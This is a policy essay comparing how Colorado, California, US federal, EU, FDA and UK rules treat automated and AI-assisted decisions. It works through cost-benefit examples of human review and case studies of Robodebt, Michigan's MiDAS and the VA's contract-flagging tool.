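Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) lists three ways an output may have material influence under the adopted rules: the decision-maker may review it, the employer may use it to filter or narrow the information considered, or the employer may use it to decide without meaningful human involvement. The third fills a gap in the presumption drafted in August, which was written for cases where a decision-maker receives the output. That draft did not describe automatic rejections well, although they were plainly a material influence under the Act itself.

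The adopted rules also mention time, which neither August standard did. An employer can show that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information, had the authority and expertise to do so, and "had the time reasonably necessary". The reference to time is valuable because employers can check it with simple arithmetic. A recruiter who closed 50 files in 25 minutes had an average of 30 seconds for each, whatever authority her job description gives her.

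Under the rules, Colorado presumes that AI scores had a material influence on a hiring decision if the manager saw them while deciding, even if the manager also reviewed work samples and interviewed every candidate. The employer can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of that review, but it cannot do so if the manager hired the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

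The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gives other examples to illustrate what employers must disclose. In one, software does not recommend a developer for promotion, and the employer owes her an explanation even though two people review the result. In another, an employer uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Under the draft, the other 77 are entitled to notice, and the employer may add the required information to a notice it already sends under federal credit-reporting law. Being left off the shortlist therefore counts as an adverse outcome, even though nobody has yet decided whom to hire.

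An employer whose staff do read candidates' files may be unable to prove it. Companies tracked how quickly recruiters worked, but Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they decided on a candidate.

### When Colorado can enforce the law

The rules were not yet final in early December 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) sets out the remaining steps: the attorney general issues a formal opinion, the state files the rules and the opinion with its Secretary of State, and the rules become final 20 days after publication.

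Enforcement also depends on a lawsuit in Colorado federal court, where xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, is challenging the Act. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act, or until 17 December, counting from 19 November. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. Moore & Van Allen caution that xAI might not file one. The Act can therefore take effect on 1 January before the attorney general can enforce it.

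Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Staney notes that companies have 60 days to correct a violation and that the Act gives applicants no new right to sue. An applicant who doubts that anyone read her file can still request a human review and complain to the attorney general.

### California and the federal government

California's regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but apply only when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that this means using an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

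Colorado's rebuttal evidence contains much the same elements, but Colorado presumes the Act applies unless the employer has evidence that it doesn't. In California, an employer that believes its recruiter meets the three conditions can conclude that the regulations do not apply, even if it has not proved this.

Whether a recruiter counts as involved in a decision affects what applicants are told. Before a business uses a covered system, California requires it to give people a notice explaining their rights to opt out and to obtain information. Businesses must generally offer either an alternative process or an appeal to a human reviewer, with some exceptions for hiring tools. If an employer wrongly classifies its recruiter as involved, an applicant may receive none of this and may never learn that there was something to dispute.

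California's regulations also exempt many small firms, because they cover only businesses that reach roughly $28 million in annual revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado has no such threshold, so a 20-person firm that subscribes to a résumé-ranking tool could have duties there but not in California.

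The federal government applies a third standard to its own agencies' use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, classes AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as someone's civil rights or access to employment. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

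The wording "a principal basis" allows more than one, so an agency cannot avoid the definition by naming another important factor. Human oversight does not rule out a high-impact finding either. In these respects the memorandum is stricter than California's regulations, but it requires much more influence than Colorado's Standard 1 does. Software with a fifth of the weight, as in Ana and Ben's case, would be more than trivial under Colorado's standard but probably not a principal basis under the memorandum.

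### The task the system performs

The EU's AI Act avoids measuring weight in most cases. It lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, among them filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) then exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. A provider, the Act's term for a developer, can rely on the exemption if the system is intended for one of four tasks:

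- performing a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications;
- improving the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter;
- detecting departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating files.

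The exemption never applies if the system profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their predicted performance at work. Software that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job is therefore high-risk, even if its supplier describes the ranking as preparation for the recruiter. Sorting applications by date of arrival is not profiling, because it does not evaluate the applicants.

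This approach lets providers and regulators classify a system before anyone uses it. A provider that claims the exemption has to document its reasoning before it sells the system. It does not need to know whether one client's recruiters read files for six minutes and another's for 30 seconds.

The drawback is that a modest task can have a large effect. Suppose a hospital uses software to copy qualifications from nurses' CVs into a table, then rejects everyone whose entry shows no nursing licence. Copying is a narrow procedural task and involves no evaluation of the nurses. But if the software misses a licence listed in a footnote, the hospital rejects a licensed nurse. The provider might have to answer for material influence under the general condition in Article 6(3), but it would have little reason to notice the problem if it checked only the list of tasks.

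The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

### Whether a professional can check the basis

One test in American medical law depends on what the user of a recommendation can verify. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support software is not a medical device, and so is exempt from FDA device regulation, if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns. It must work with medical information about a patient or with other medical knowledge. It must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Finally, it must let the professional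 review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Suppose software recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic because a patient's kidneys are working poorly. If it displays the laboratory result and the dosing guideline it used, a doctor can compare them and reach her own conclusion. If it displays only "reduce dose: 91 per cent confidence", she can accept or reject the advice but cannot check it.

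The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains what a developer should provide, including the intended use, the inputs, a plain-language account of the logic, the data behind it, how the developer validated it, known limitations and missing patient information. Urgency also matters under the guidance, because a doctor who must act within minutes is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, however well the software presents it.

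The 2022 version treated software that gives a single specific recommendation as a device, and expected exempt software to offer options. Under the January revision, the FDA intends not to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This seems reasonable, because listing inappropriate treatments would not make the appropriate one easier to check.

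The FDA's criterion concerns whether a doctor is able to check the software's recommendation, which a test of the recommendation's weight in her decision leaves out. Checking matters because a recommendation can deserve a great deal of influence if the doctor has checked it and found it right. But a developer can satisfy the criterion with a well-designed screen that busy doctors ignore. The criterion also does little about alerts that the software fails to give.

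### One hiring pipeline under five tests

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and uses software to rank them by predicted job performance. A recruiter sees the top 50 with their scores. She spends six minutes on each file, or five hours, and invites eight people to interview. Nobody opens the other 950 files, which would take another 95 hours to review.

The table applies each test as if the employer were subject to it, but the OMB memorandum covers federal agencies, and the FDA criterion has no legal force in hiring.

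| Test | The 950 nobody reads | The 50 the recruiter reads |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado: material influence | The Act applies. The ranking screened these applicants out, and the employer has no human review to offer as rebuttal. | The presumption applies because the recruiter saw the scores. The employer may rebut it with evidence of her review. |
| California: substantial replacement | The regulations probably apply, because no person analysed these applications. | They do not apply if the recruiter understands the scores, analyses the files and can decide differently. |
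| OMB: principal basis | The ranking is high-impact, as it was the only basis for passing these people over. | It is probably not high-impact if the files largely determine her choice. |
| EU AI Act: task and profiling | The system is high-risk because it profiles applicants. | The answer is the same, however carefully she reads. |
| FDA criterion, by analogy | The system fails, since nobody is in a position to review the basis of the ranking. | It passes if she can see the reasons for each score and check them in the time she has. |

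The tests largely agree that the ranking decided the outcome for the 950 applicants below the top 50. The recruiter did not scroll down to applicant 51 and had no time to. Under any test that considers what people did, an employer would therefore have a weak argument that a person remained in control of the whole list because she could have scrolled down. The argument is somewhat stronger in California, where an employer could claim that the significant decision is the final choice of whom to hire, but the ranking was still the final decision for the applicant in 400th place.

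The three tests differ on the 50. Under the EU's test, the recruiter's work doesn't affect how the law classifies the system. Under California's, it can remove the employer's duties altogether. Colorado's test falls between these because her work counts only if the employer can prove it.

Suppose she now has 30 seconds per file and invites the eight highest-ranked applicants every time. California's regulations would apply to the 50 as well if a regulator established that she had not analysed the files. The ranking would become a principal basis for her decisions under the OMB memorandum, and Colorado's presumption would stand. The tests therefore give the same result when human review is nominal, provided that someone discovers that it is.

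### Trivial uses and nominal humans

Business groups argue that Colorado's test covers too much. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) objects that "non-de minimis" is a much lower threshold than California's and could disrupt routine commercial and employment operations. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the October presumption should be narrowed to the statutory standard. He also criticises the department for publishing no quantitative estimate of compliance costs.

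The Act expressly lets the attorney general clarify material influence with presumptions, so it is not clear that the presumption exceeds the statute. A better argument against the presumption is that "non-de minimis" may exclude very little. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) remarks that an output will be more than trivial in most situations, since otherwise an employer would have no reason to use the tool. If so, an employer would start with the same duties whether or not it had a careful recruiter.

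Those duties can add hours of work. Suppose the employer hires one person and sends explanations to the 999 others, mostly by automated e-mail. If 2 per cent of them request a human review and each review takes half an hour, the 20 reviews take about ten hours, twice as long as the recruiter spent on the original 50 files. Colorado limits this burden with the condition that review be commercially reasonable. Mondaq reports that the October draft called for weighing the seriousness and reversibility of the harm against the company's size and the cost of review, among other considerations. A small firm might therefore owe a rejected applicant an explanation but not a full reconsideration.

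Very broad tests can also make notices less useful. If every rejection letter mentions automated technology, applicants cannot tell whether the software rejected them or supplied a number that nobody relied on. Colorado's requirement to describe the tool's role helps only if employers write something more specific than a standard paragraph.

The weakness of narrow tests is that an employer can avoid duties by adding a person without changing any decisions. It could give a recruiter an hour of training, access to the files and a button marked "override", and claim that she meets California's three conditions. This would be unlawful if she never analysed the information, because the conditions require her to. But the employer decides first whether she meets the conditions, and applicants who receive no notice have little reason to question that decision. New York City's hiring law leaves a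 similar judgment to employers, and the UK's standard of meaningful human involvement also depends on what the person does in practice.

Consumer groups including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay have urged Colorado to adopt stronger rules. An EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing.

An overly broad test is easier to correct than an overly narrow one. An employer that faces unnecessary duties knows about them, can measure their cost and can collect evidence to rebut the presumption. An applicant wrongly left unprotected by a narrow test usually knows nothing about the software and has no access to the employer's records. This is a good reason to begin with a broad presumption that employers can rebut, as Colorado does, especially where the initial duty is only to explain a decision.

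The case for rebuttal is much stronger for the 50 applicants whose files the recruiter read than for the 950 whose files she did not open. A careful reading of one applicant's file is not evidence about an applicant whose file was never opened, so an employer should not be able to rely on her five hours of work for both groups. For the 50, the employer could get better evidence by hiding the scores until she had recorded a provisional yes or no for each applicant. If that took 30 seconds per file, it would add only 25 minutes to her work.

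## When an analysis may not finish without review

In this section, an analysis finishes when a decision based on it takes effect. Colorado's Act lets an employer reject applicants based on a ranking, provided it tells them about the tool and explains the rejection. The stricter 1988 US law on matching programmes forbids an agency to cut a benefit until someone has independently verified the match. Both laws cover outputs that can settle a decision, so an organisation cannot determine whether a person must review an output first just from knowing that it drives a decision.

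### The argument for mandatory review

The argument has four premises:

1. Wrong outputs do serious harm to people.
2. Some of that harm is irreversible, or the people affected do not notice the error, so correcting it later is not enough.
3. Reviewers catch enough wrong outputs to outweigh the cost of reviewing and the mistakes they add.
4. No cheaper safeguard does as well.

If all four hold, the organisation should not let the decision take effect until a person has reviewed the output.

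The best objection to the first premise is that waiting does harm too. At half an hour per file, the benefits office's 2,000 flags would take ten caseworkers about three weeks to review. That delay matters a great deal if 2,000 people are waiting for a first payment, but little if the office is recovering old overpayments, although someone who really was overpaid may run up a larger debt in the meantime. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), until recently the UK's data protection regulator, lists quicker decisions and more consistent use of rules among the benefits of automation. Assessing the premise therefore means comparing the harm of wrong outputs with the harm of delay.

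One objection to the second premise is that most of these errors concern money, which the office can repay with interest. A claimant with savings who gets her £340 back after a month has lost little. But a claimant without savings may have lost a tenancy by then, and a refund doesn't restore it. Refunds also don't help people whose cases contain errors that nobody discovers.

The third premise fails if reviewers make an accurate system worse. If the software improved until only 40 of the 2,000 flags were wrong, reviewers who catch 60 per cent of wrong flags and mistakenly clear 5 per cent of correct ones would fix 24 errors and introduce 98. The new errors would let people keep money they owe, which is less serious than taking money they don't owe, but there would be about four of them for every error fixed.

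Two safeguards that take less work could undermine the fourth premise. One is to test the software in bulk on old cases with known answers, and to automate the checks that prove reliable. Li and colleagues, who insist that people must authorise a system's goals, accept that software can do routine checking once someone has validated the check. A short program that holds any two salary records with the same employer, amount and date would catch the duplicated March salary with almost no effort. But a test covers only the version tested. HMRC, for example, piloted its Child Benefit matching with the payroll check and then rolled it out without that check.

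The other safeguard is a right of challenge, under which the organisation reviews only the decisions people dispute. The UK adopted this approach for most automated decisions in 2025. The benefits office can estimate the numbers that determine whether it is good enough.

### What reviewers have to catch

Suppose a wrong recovery costs £1,500, including the claimant's losses and the work of correcting the error, and a review costs £40. Suppose also that reviewers mistakenly clear 5 per cent of correct flags, and that the office fails to recover £500 each time.

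Reviewing all 2,000 flags costs £80,000. Reviewers also clear 90 of the 1,800 correct flags by mistake, which costs another £45,000 and brings the total to £125,000. The 200 wrong flags would do £300,000 of harm if nobody caught them, so review is worth its cost only if reviewers catch more than about 42 per cent of them. At a catch rate of 60 per cent, the office and its claimants together are £55,000 better off, while at 25 per cent they are £50,000 worse off.

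In general, let *w* be the share of flags that are wrong, *h* the cost of a wrong recovery, *r* the cost of a review, *f* the share of correct flags that reviewers clear by mistake and *m* the cost of each such mistake. The break-even catch rate is

(*r* + (1 − *w*) × *f* × *m*) / (*w* × *h*).

Changing one figure at a time shows how sensitive the result is.

| Change to the example | Catch rate needed |
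|---|---:|
| None | 42% |
| A wrong recovery costs £6,000 | 10% |
| Reviewers clear 15% of correct flags by mistake | 72% |
| 5% of flags are wrong | 85% |
| 4% of flags are wrong | Over 100% |

With 4 per cent of flags wrong, review would not be worthwhile even if reviewers caught every error. Better software therefore weakens the case for reviewing every file, and more serious consequences strengthen it. Automation bias is a reason to doubt that real reviewers would catch 42 per cent of errors.

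If the office looked only at its own accounts, it might reach a different answer, because it pays for the reviews while claimants bear most of the £1,500. If only £300 of each wrong recovery fell on the office, preventing all 200 would save it £60,000 but cost it £125,000. The reviews would look like a waste of money even if reviewers caught every error. The ICO says of automated decisions generally that individuals, rather than the organisations that use the systems, often bear the delay, stress or unfair outcomes that errors cause. This is a good reason to require review by law, since an organisation that weighs only its own costs will review too little.

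### One rule, 1,200 wrong flags

The calculation assumes that errors are scattered, like the duplicated salary. Suppose the office instead starts estimating monthly income by dividing annual income by 12, and this makes 1,200 of the month's 2,000 flags wrong. The number of flags looks normal, so it doesn't reveal the problem. If the office recovers money from all 1,200 people, it does £1.8 million of harm, six times the usual amount.

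A catch rate measured in ordinary months is a poor guide to a month when a new rule is wrong. With 200 scattered errors and a catch rate of 60 per cent, about 66 to 94 wrong flags get through in nearly every month. But caseworkers who trust the new rule will confirm all 1,200 flags, because each file is consistent with the rule. If one of them realises that the rule is wrong and tells her manager, the office can cancel all 1,200, whereas clearing the files on her own desk helps only those claimants.

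The office could protect itself by holding the whole batch while staff investigate 50 flags chosen at random. Suppose they find every error in the sample by phoning employers and obtaining payslips, at £200 per file. About 30 or more of the 50 flags would be wrong this month, compared with about five in a normal month, and that difference is far too large to be chance. Checking the sample would cost £10,000 and could prevent £1.8 million of harm.

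In a normal month, though, checking the same sample corrects only about five of the 200 wrong flags, because scattered errors are corrected only when someone looks at the individual case. Shared errors therefore justify a compulsory stop before release but not, by themselves, reading every file.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a rule much like the one in the example. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the public inquiry, explains that the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to 2010–11 and relied heavily on "income averaging". The department divided a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly across the year's fortnights and compared each share with the income she had reported for that fortnight.

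For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She correctly reports no income for the last 13, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. The tax record and her reports are both correct, and the error comes from the averaging rule.

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people.

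Accounts differ on how much checking there was. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* says the department issued debt notices without human oversight, whereas the EDPS describes staff who were formally responsible for validating them. The difference may matter less than it seems, because an employee who checked the division and the subtraction would have found both correct. To detect the error, she would have needed fortnightly payslips or the authority to object to averaging.

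Robodebt is therefore strong evidence that an agency needs to stop a bad rule before it takes effect, and weaker evidence that reading each file would have been enough. People also chose the rule and kept it. The summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Complaints had revealed the fault, but the government continued to raise debts from averaged income alone for almost three more years, until November 2019.

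Putting things right took even longer. In 2020 the government decided to zero every debt that involved averaging. The next year the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as covering interest for certain claimants. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, notes that new evidence then emerged from the Royal Commission, and approved a larger settlement to replace the first. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than all the debts it wrongly raised. No settlement can reverse the harm to people who, according to the same report, went without food or took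 their own lives.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the figures disagreed, MiDAS could send the claimant questions, find that she had committed fraud and start collecting the money without any staff reviewing the case. It sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread annual income over fortnights. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment. Many people had stopped claiming and no longer checked the online accounts where the agency sent its questions, and failing to answer could lead to a finding of fraud.

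The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. When it later reviewed its old cases, it found that 85 per cent of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. In total, roughly 44,000 findings were wrong.

The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so we can't conclude that staff halved the error rate. For example, staff may have handled more cases in which the claimant had answered the questions, and those cases may have differed in other ways from the ones that software finished alone.

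The review also covered only cases that ended in a finding of fraud. It left out the accusations that staff dropped, so the published figures are consistent with staff catching most of the wrong accusations or none of them. Suppose staff received 1,000 accusations, of which 850 were wrong, the same proportion as in the automated cases. If they upheld all 150 correct accusations and 118 of the wrong ones, 44 per cent of their findings would be wrong, but they would have caught 86 per cent of the wrong accusations. If instead 440 of the 1,000 accusations were wrong and staff approved everything, 44 per cent of their findings would again be wrong, and they would have caught none of the wrong accusations.

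The 44 per cent figure does show that involving staff did not make the findings safe. With penalties of that size, the 85 per cent error rate in the fully automated cases is unacceptable no matter how staff would have performed. Checking even a small sample would have revealed it before the agency accused tens of thousands of people.

### The UK's move from prohibition to challenge

The UK once had the same rule as Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, with the same three exceptions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that rule on 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy quotes the ICO as saying that the law moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

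An organisation may now fully automate most significant decisions, but it must tell people about each decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. The old prohibition still applies mainly to decisions that use special category data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. To fully automate these decisions, an organisation needs either the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that calls for the decision.

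Human intervention under the new rules is a form of appeal. According to the draft guidance in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), it happens after the decision, when the person affected requests it. The reviewer should have the training and authority to change the result and should see the original data and any new evidence. Spot checks do not satisfy the requirement, because the person affected must be able to start the review. The organisation has one month to respond, and up to two more if the request is complex. The Act does not require it to suspend the decision while the person waits.

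The case for this approach is stronger than critics often allow. Suppose the benefits office reviews nothing in advance, but 30 per cent of the 200 wrongly charged claimants challenge the decision, as do 5 per cent of the 1,800 who were overpaid. Staff handle these 150 challenges at £40 each and decide them all correctly. That is a generous assumption, though a claimant who brings a payslip makes the job easier. If a later correction undoes £1,000 of the £1,500 harm, the 60 corrections are worth £60,000 and the challenges cost £6,000. The net gain of £54,000 is almost the same as the £55,000 from reviewing every file with a 60 per cent catch rate.

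| Wrongly charged claimants who challenge | Net gain |
|---|---:|
| 10% | £15,600 |
| 30% | £54,000 |
| 60% | £111,600 |

A right of challenge works better than advance review if most wrongly charged people come forward, but it does far worse if few do or if the correction comes too late to undo much of the harm. If 30 per cent challenge and only £200 of the harm is reversible, the net gain falls to £6,000.

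Few people are likely to challenge an automated decision. The ICO lists as barriers unclear routes of challenge, insufficient explanations, and people not knowing that software made the decision. Its separate report on recruitment, which Inside Privacy summarises, found that many employers described their tools as decision support although no person was meaningfully involved. An applicant to such an employer would probably never hear of her right to human intervention.

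The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, warned Parliament that the Act does not clearly require a personal notice when the decision is made, so an organisation might rely on general wording in an online privacy notice. The draft guidance partly meets this objection by calling for organisations to explain the particular decision and how to challenge it. The guidance was still not final in November 2026, when the Information Commission, which had replaced the ICO in September, listed it as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to apply before 2027.

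A deeper problem is that the remaining prohibition depends on the kind of data rather than the harm. It may cover a £20 error in a disability payment, because the decision uses health data, but may not cover an error that makes someone lose her housing benefit and then her home, because income and rent are not special category data. The Public Law Project gives the example of England's 2020 A-level results, when an algorithm downgraded disadvantaged students' grades without using sensitive data.

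The same Act has a different rule for people who cannot challenge a decision. Police and similar bodies may withhold the four safeguards where, for example, telling a suspect would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even though nobody has asked. Parliament thus accepted that a right of challenge cannot replace human review when the person cannot use that right. That reasoning applies equally to a claimant who has the right but does not know about the decision.

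### Four conditions

Severity, irreversibility, shared error and weak means of contesting an output are all reasons to review it before it takes effect, but they work in different ways.

Severity alone is rarely enough to require advance review. A wrong tax bill for £6,000 is serious, but if the taxpayer has three months to pay and can suspend the bill with a short letter, a review on request may be enough. The case for advance review is much stronger if the tax office can take the money at once and the taxpayer cannot recover what she loses as a result. It is also stronger if she is unlikely to contest the bill because she is ill, doesn't understand it or never receives it.

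Even a small loss per person can be unacceptable when the same error affects many people. If a wrong rule takes £30 from each of 400,000 people, they lose £12 million in total, and few of them will write to complain about £30. No individual case looks serious enough to justify a review, so the office has to consider the batch as a whole.

An analysis should not finish without review if its errors could do serious harm, either to one person or in total across many people, and correcting them later is unlikely to undo the harm. If the risk is one wrong rule applied across a batch, staff can hold the batch while they review a sample. If errors are scattered and the harm to each person is severe and lasting, someone needs to review every case.

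Even if reviewers catch too few errors for review to help, the organisation should not skip it, because it can also decline to act. In an ordinary month, the benefits office recovers £900,000 from 1,800 correct flags and causes £300,000 of harm, so acting on unreviewed flags is better than discarding them. In the month with the wrong rule, it recovers at most £400,000 and causes at least £1.8 million of harm, so discarding the flags would be far better. An office that cannot tell which kind of month it is in should wait until it can.

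### An urgent fraud block

At two in the morning, a bank's software detects what looks like a thief emptying a customer's account. A rule that every significant decision must wait for a person would fail here, because the money would be gone before the reviewer started work at nine.

The block can still meet the conditions if the bank makes it easy to reverse. The bank could stop the suspicious transfer but leave the customer's card working, then let her release the transfer by telephone. It could also let the software impose the block immediately but have it expire after 24 hours unless an employee has reviewed the case and renewed it. If the bank has too few reviewers, the customer then regains access to her money by default.

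Freezing the whole account is more dangerous because a customer without a second account may be unable to buy food. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO's draft guidance uses frozen accounts as an example of a decision that is significant for some people but not others. The guidance encourages organisations to give everyone the safeguards unless they can confidently tell the two groups apart.

The Public Law Project raises a similar-looking case in which the government automatically suspends someone's Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, because software predicts that she may be a fraud risk. This suspension is also temporary, but it is much less urgent. If the department pays her for another month and later finds she wasn't entitled to the money, it can usually recover it from later payments, whereas wrongly withholding the payment may cause her to miss her rent. Calling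 a measure provisional doesn't justify taking it before review, because most of the harm may occur in the first month.

### Automatic approvals

Organisations can avoid much of the delay from human review by automating approvals but not refusals. Out of 1,000 benefit applications, software might approve 700 within minutes and send the other 300 to caseworkers, who can approve or refuse them. No one loses a payment without human review, and staff have more time for difficult cases. Wrong approvals cost the office money, but it can measure them by checking a sample.

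UK law reflects this difference only in part. For police and similar bodies, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* counts a decision as significant only if its effect is adverse. For everyone else, any legal effect is enough, so even a welcome approval triggers the four safeguards. The broader definition has some merit, because an approval may be less favourable than it looks. A bank that automatically approves £3,000 for someone who asked for £5,000 has also refused her £2,000. When software approves a tenant for the last available flat, someone else loses it. A benefit paid in error may become a debt a year later, which is how the claimants in the running example got into difficulty.

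If caseworkers know that software has already approved every easy case, they may treat each of the 300 applications sent to them as a probable refusal. The office can reduce this effect by mixing in some unmarked applications that the software would have approved. It should also compare waiting times between groups. If software immediately approves 80 per cent of applicants from one group and 50 per cent from another, the second group will wait longer on average even if the final approval rates are identical.

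### Medical denials

Some American states have written this asymmetry into health insurance law. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI to approve requests but not to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make those decisions after considering the patient's own history and circumstances.

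Human review should come before an insurer denies an operation based on automated analysis. Wrongly denying an operation can do severe and permanent harm, and a sick patient may find it hard to gather evidence and appeal. An insurer's criteria apply to thousands of patients, so one wrong criterion can lead to many wrong denials.

Requiring a clinician to decide does not guarantee a careful decision. A doctor who signs 60 denials an hour has a minute for each, and may see only a summary that software wrote. Insurers can also avoid a formal denial. If software repeatedly marks requests as incomplete, patients go without treatment although no one has refused it. This is why it is useful that California's rule also covers delay. The rule limits review too, because a request that waits three weeks for a clinician has also been delayed. The insurer therefore needs enough clinicians to answer while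 the treatment can still help.

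## What to confirm before an analysis runs

An insurer's software can deny hundreds of operations because of one wrong criterion, and a doctor who reviews the denials one at a time may never notice the pattern. If someone has to confirm the criteria before the software runs, they can remove the wrong one before it affects any patient. They cannot find an error in one person's record this way, so organisations still need to review the outputs.

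### Faults that are visible in advance

The benefits office's specification can go wrong in at least five places, starting with the question it is meant to answer. The office wants to know who was overpaid, but the software finds people whose recorded income exceeds what they declared. If claimants may earn £200 a month before their benefit falls, someone who earned £150 and declared nothing was not overpaid. A programmer might miss this, but an approver who knows the benefit rules would see it at once.

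The population can be wrong if it includes people who stopped claiming halfway through the month, since their later wages do not matter. The data join, which pairs each declaration with an income record, can be wrong if it matches on surname and date of birth instead of national insurance number, because some claimants would then be paired with a stranger's wages. Counting the pairs often reveals this error, since 40,000 declarations should not produce 40,900 pairs.

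The threshold may be £10 instead of £100. The intended use may also require more accuracy than the software has. If one flag in ten is wrong, a flag is a good reason to ask for a payslip, but not to cut a payment automatically.

An approver may still read a bad rule and think it sensible. The officials who ran Robodebt could always see its averaging rule. Confirmation therefore depends on an approver who understands the subject and is willing to refuse.

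### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025 President Trump ordered government agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, had tens of thousands to review. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer in the administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a program that used a language model to label contracts "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel them. He started on 17 March and finished the first version the next day. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

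ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained the program and published parts of its instructions in *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to "Munch" Contracts Related to Veterans' Health* (2025). The instructions had several visible faults. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The instructions exempted contracts that directly supported patient care but did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits", and the model flagged internet service for VA offices. Another rule flagged work that VA staff could do themselves, although the department had a hiring freeze and aimed to cut about 80,000 jobs. A hospital manager given a one-page specification could have objected to all of these faults before the program processed any contracts.

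Other faults would have shown up only in a trial. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and a public database held the correct figures. If the program covered all 76,000 contracts that the VA says it is reviewing, these would be 1.4 per cent of the total, and a random sample of 30 would have only about a 35 per cent chance of including at least one. But sorting the values would have shown the same figure about 1,100 times, and adding up those entries would have given roughly $37 billion. A trial should therefore check totals and repeated values as well as individual cases.

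The model flagged one contract even though it had entered "not found" in every field. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients. Deliberately adding a few contracts with missing information to the sample would probably have exposed this problem.

Lavingia revised the program after seeing results, but ProPublica found that the corrections for past errors all concerned contracts the program had failed to flag. A program corrected only for missed cases is likely to flag too much. A sample needs both flagged and unflagged cases to show wrong flags as well as missed cases.

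The VA told ProPublica that its staff, including contracting experts, review a contract several times before cancelling it. Lavingia said that VA employees fixed the incorrect values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA cancelled at least two dozen flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research, but this does not show that the program caused the cancellations. Whether it did is also hard to investigate. Democratic members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs counted 655 cancelled contracts and, as ProPublica reported, found significant errors in the lists the department had disclosed earlier.

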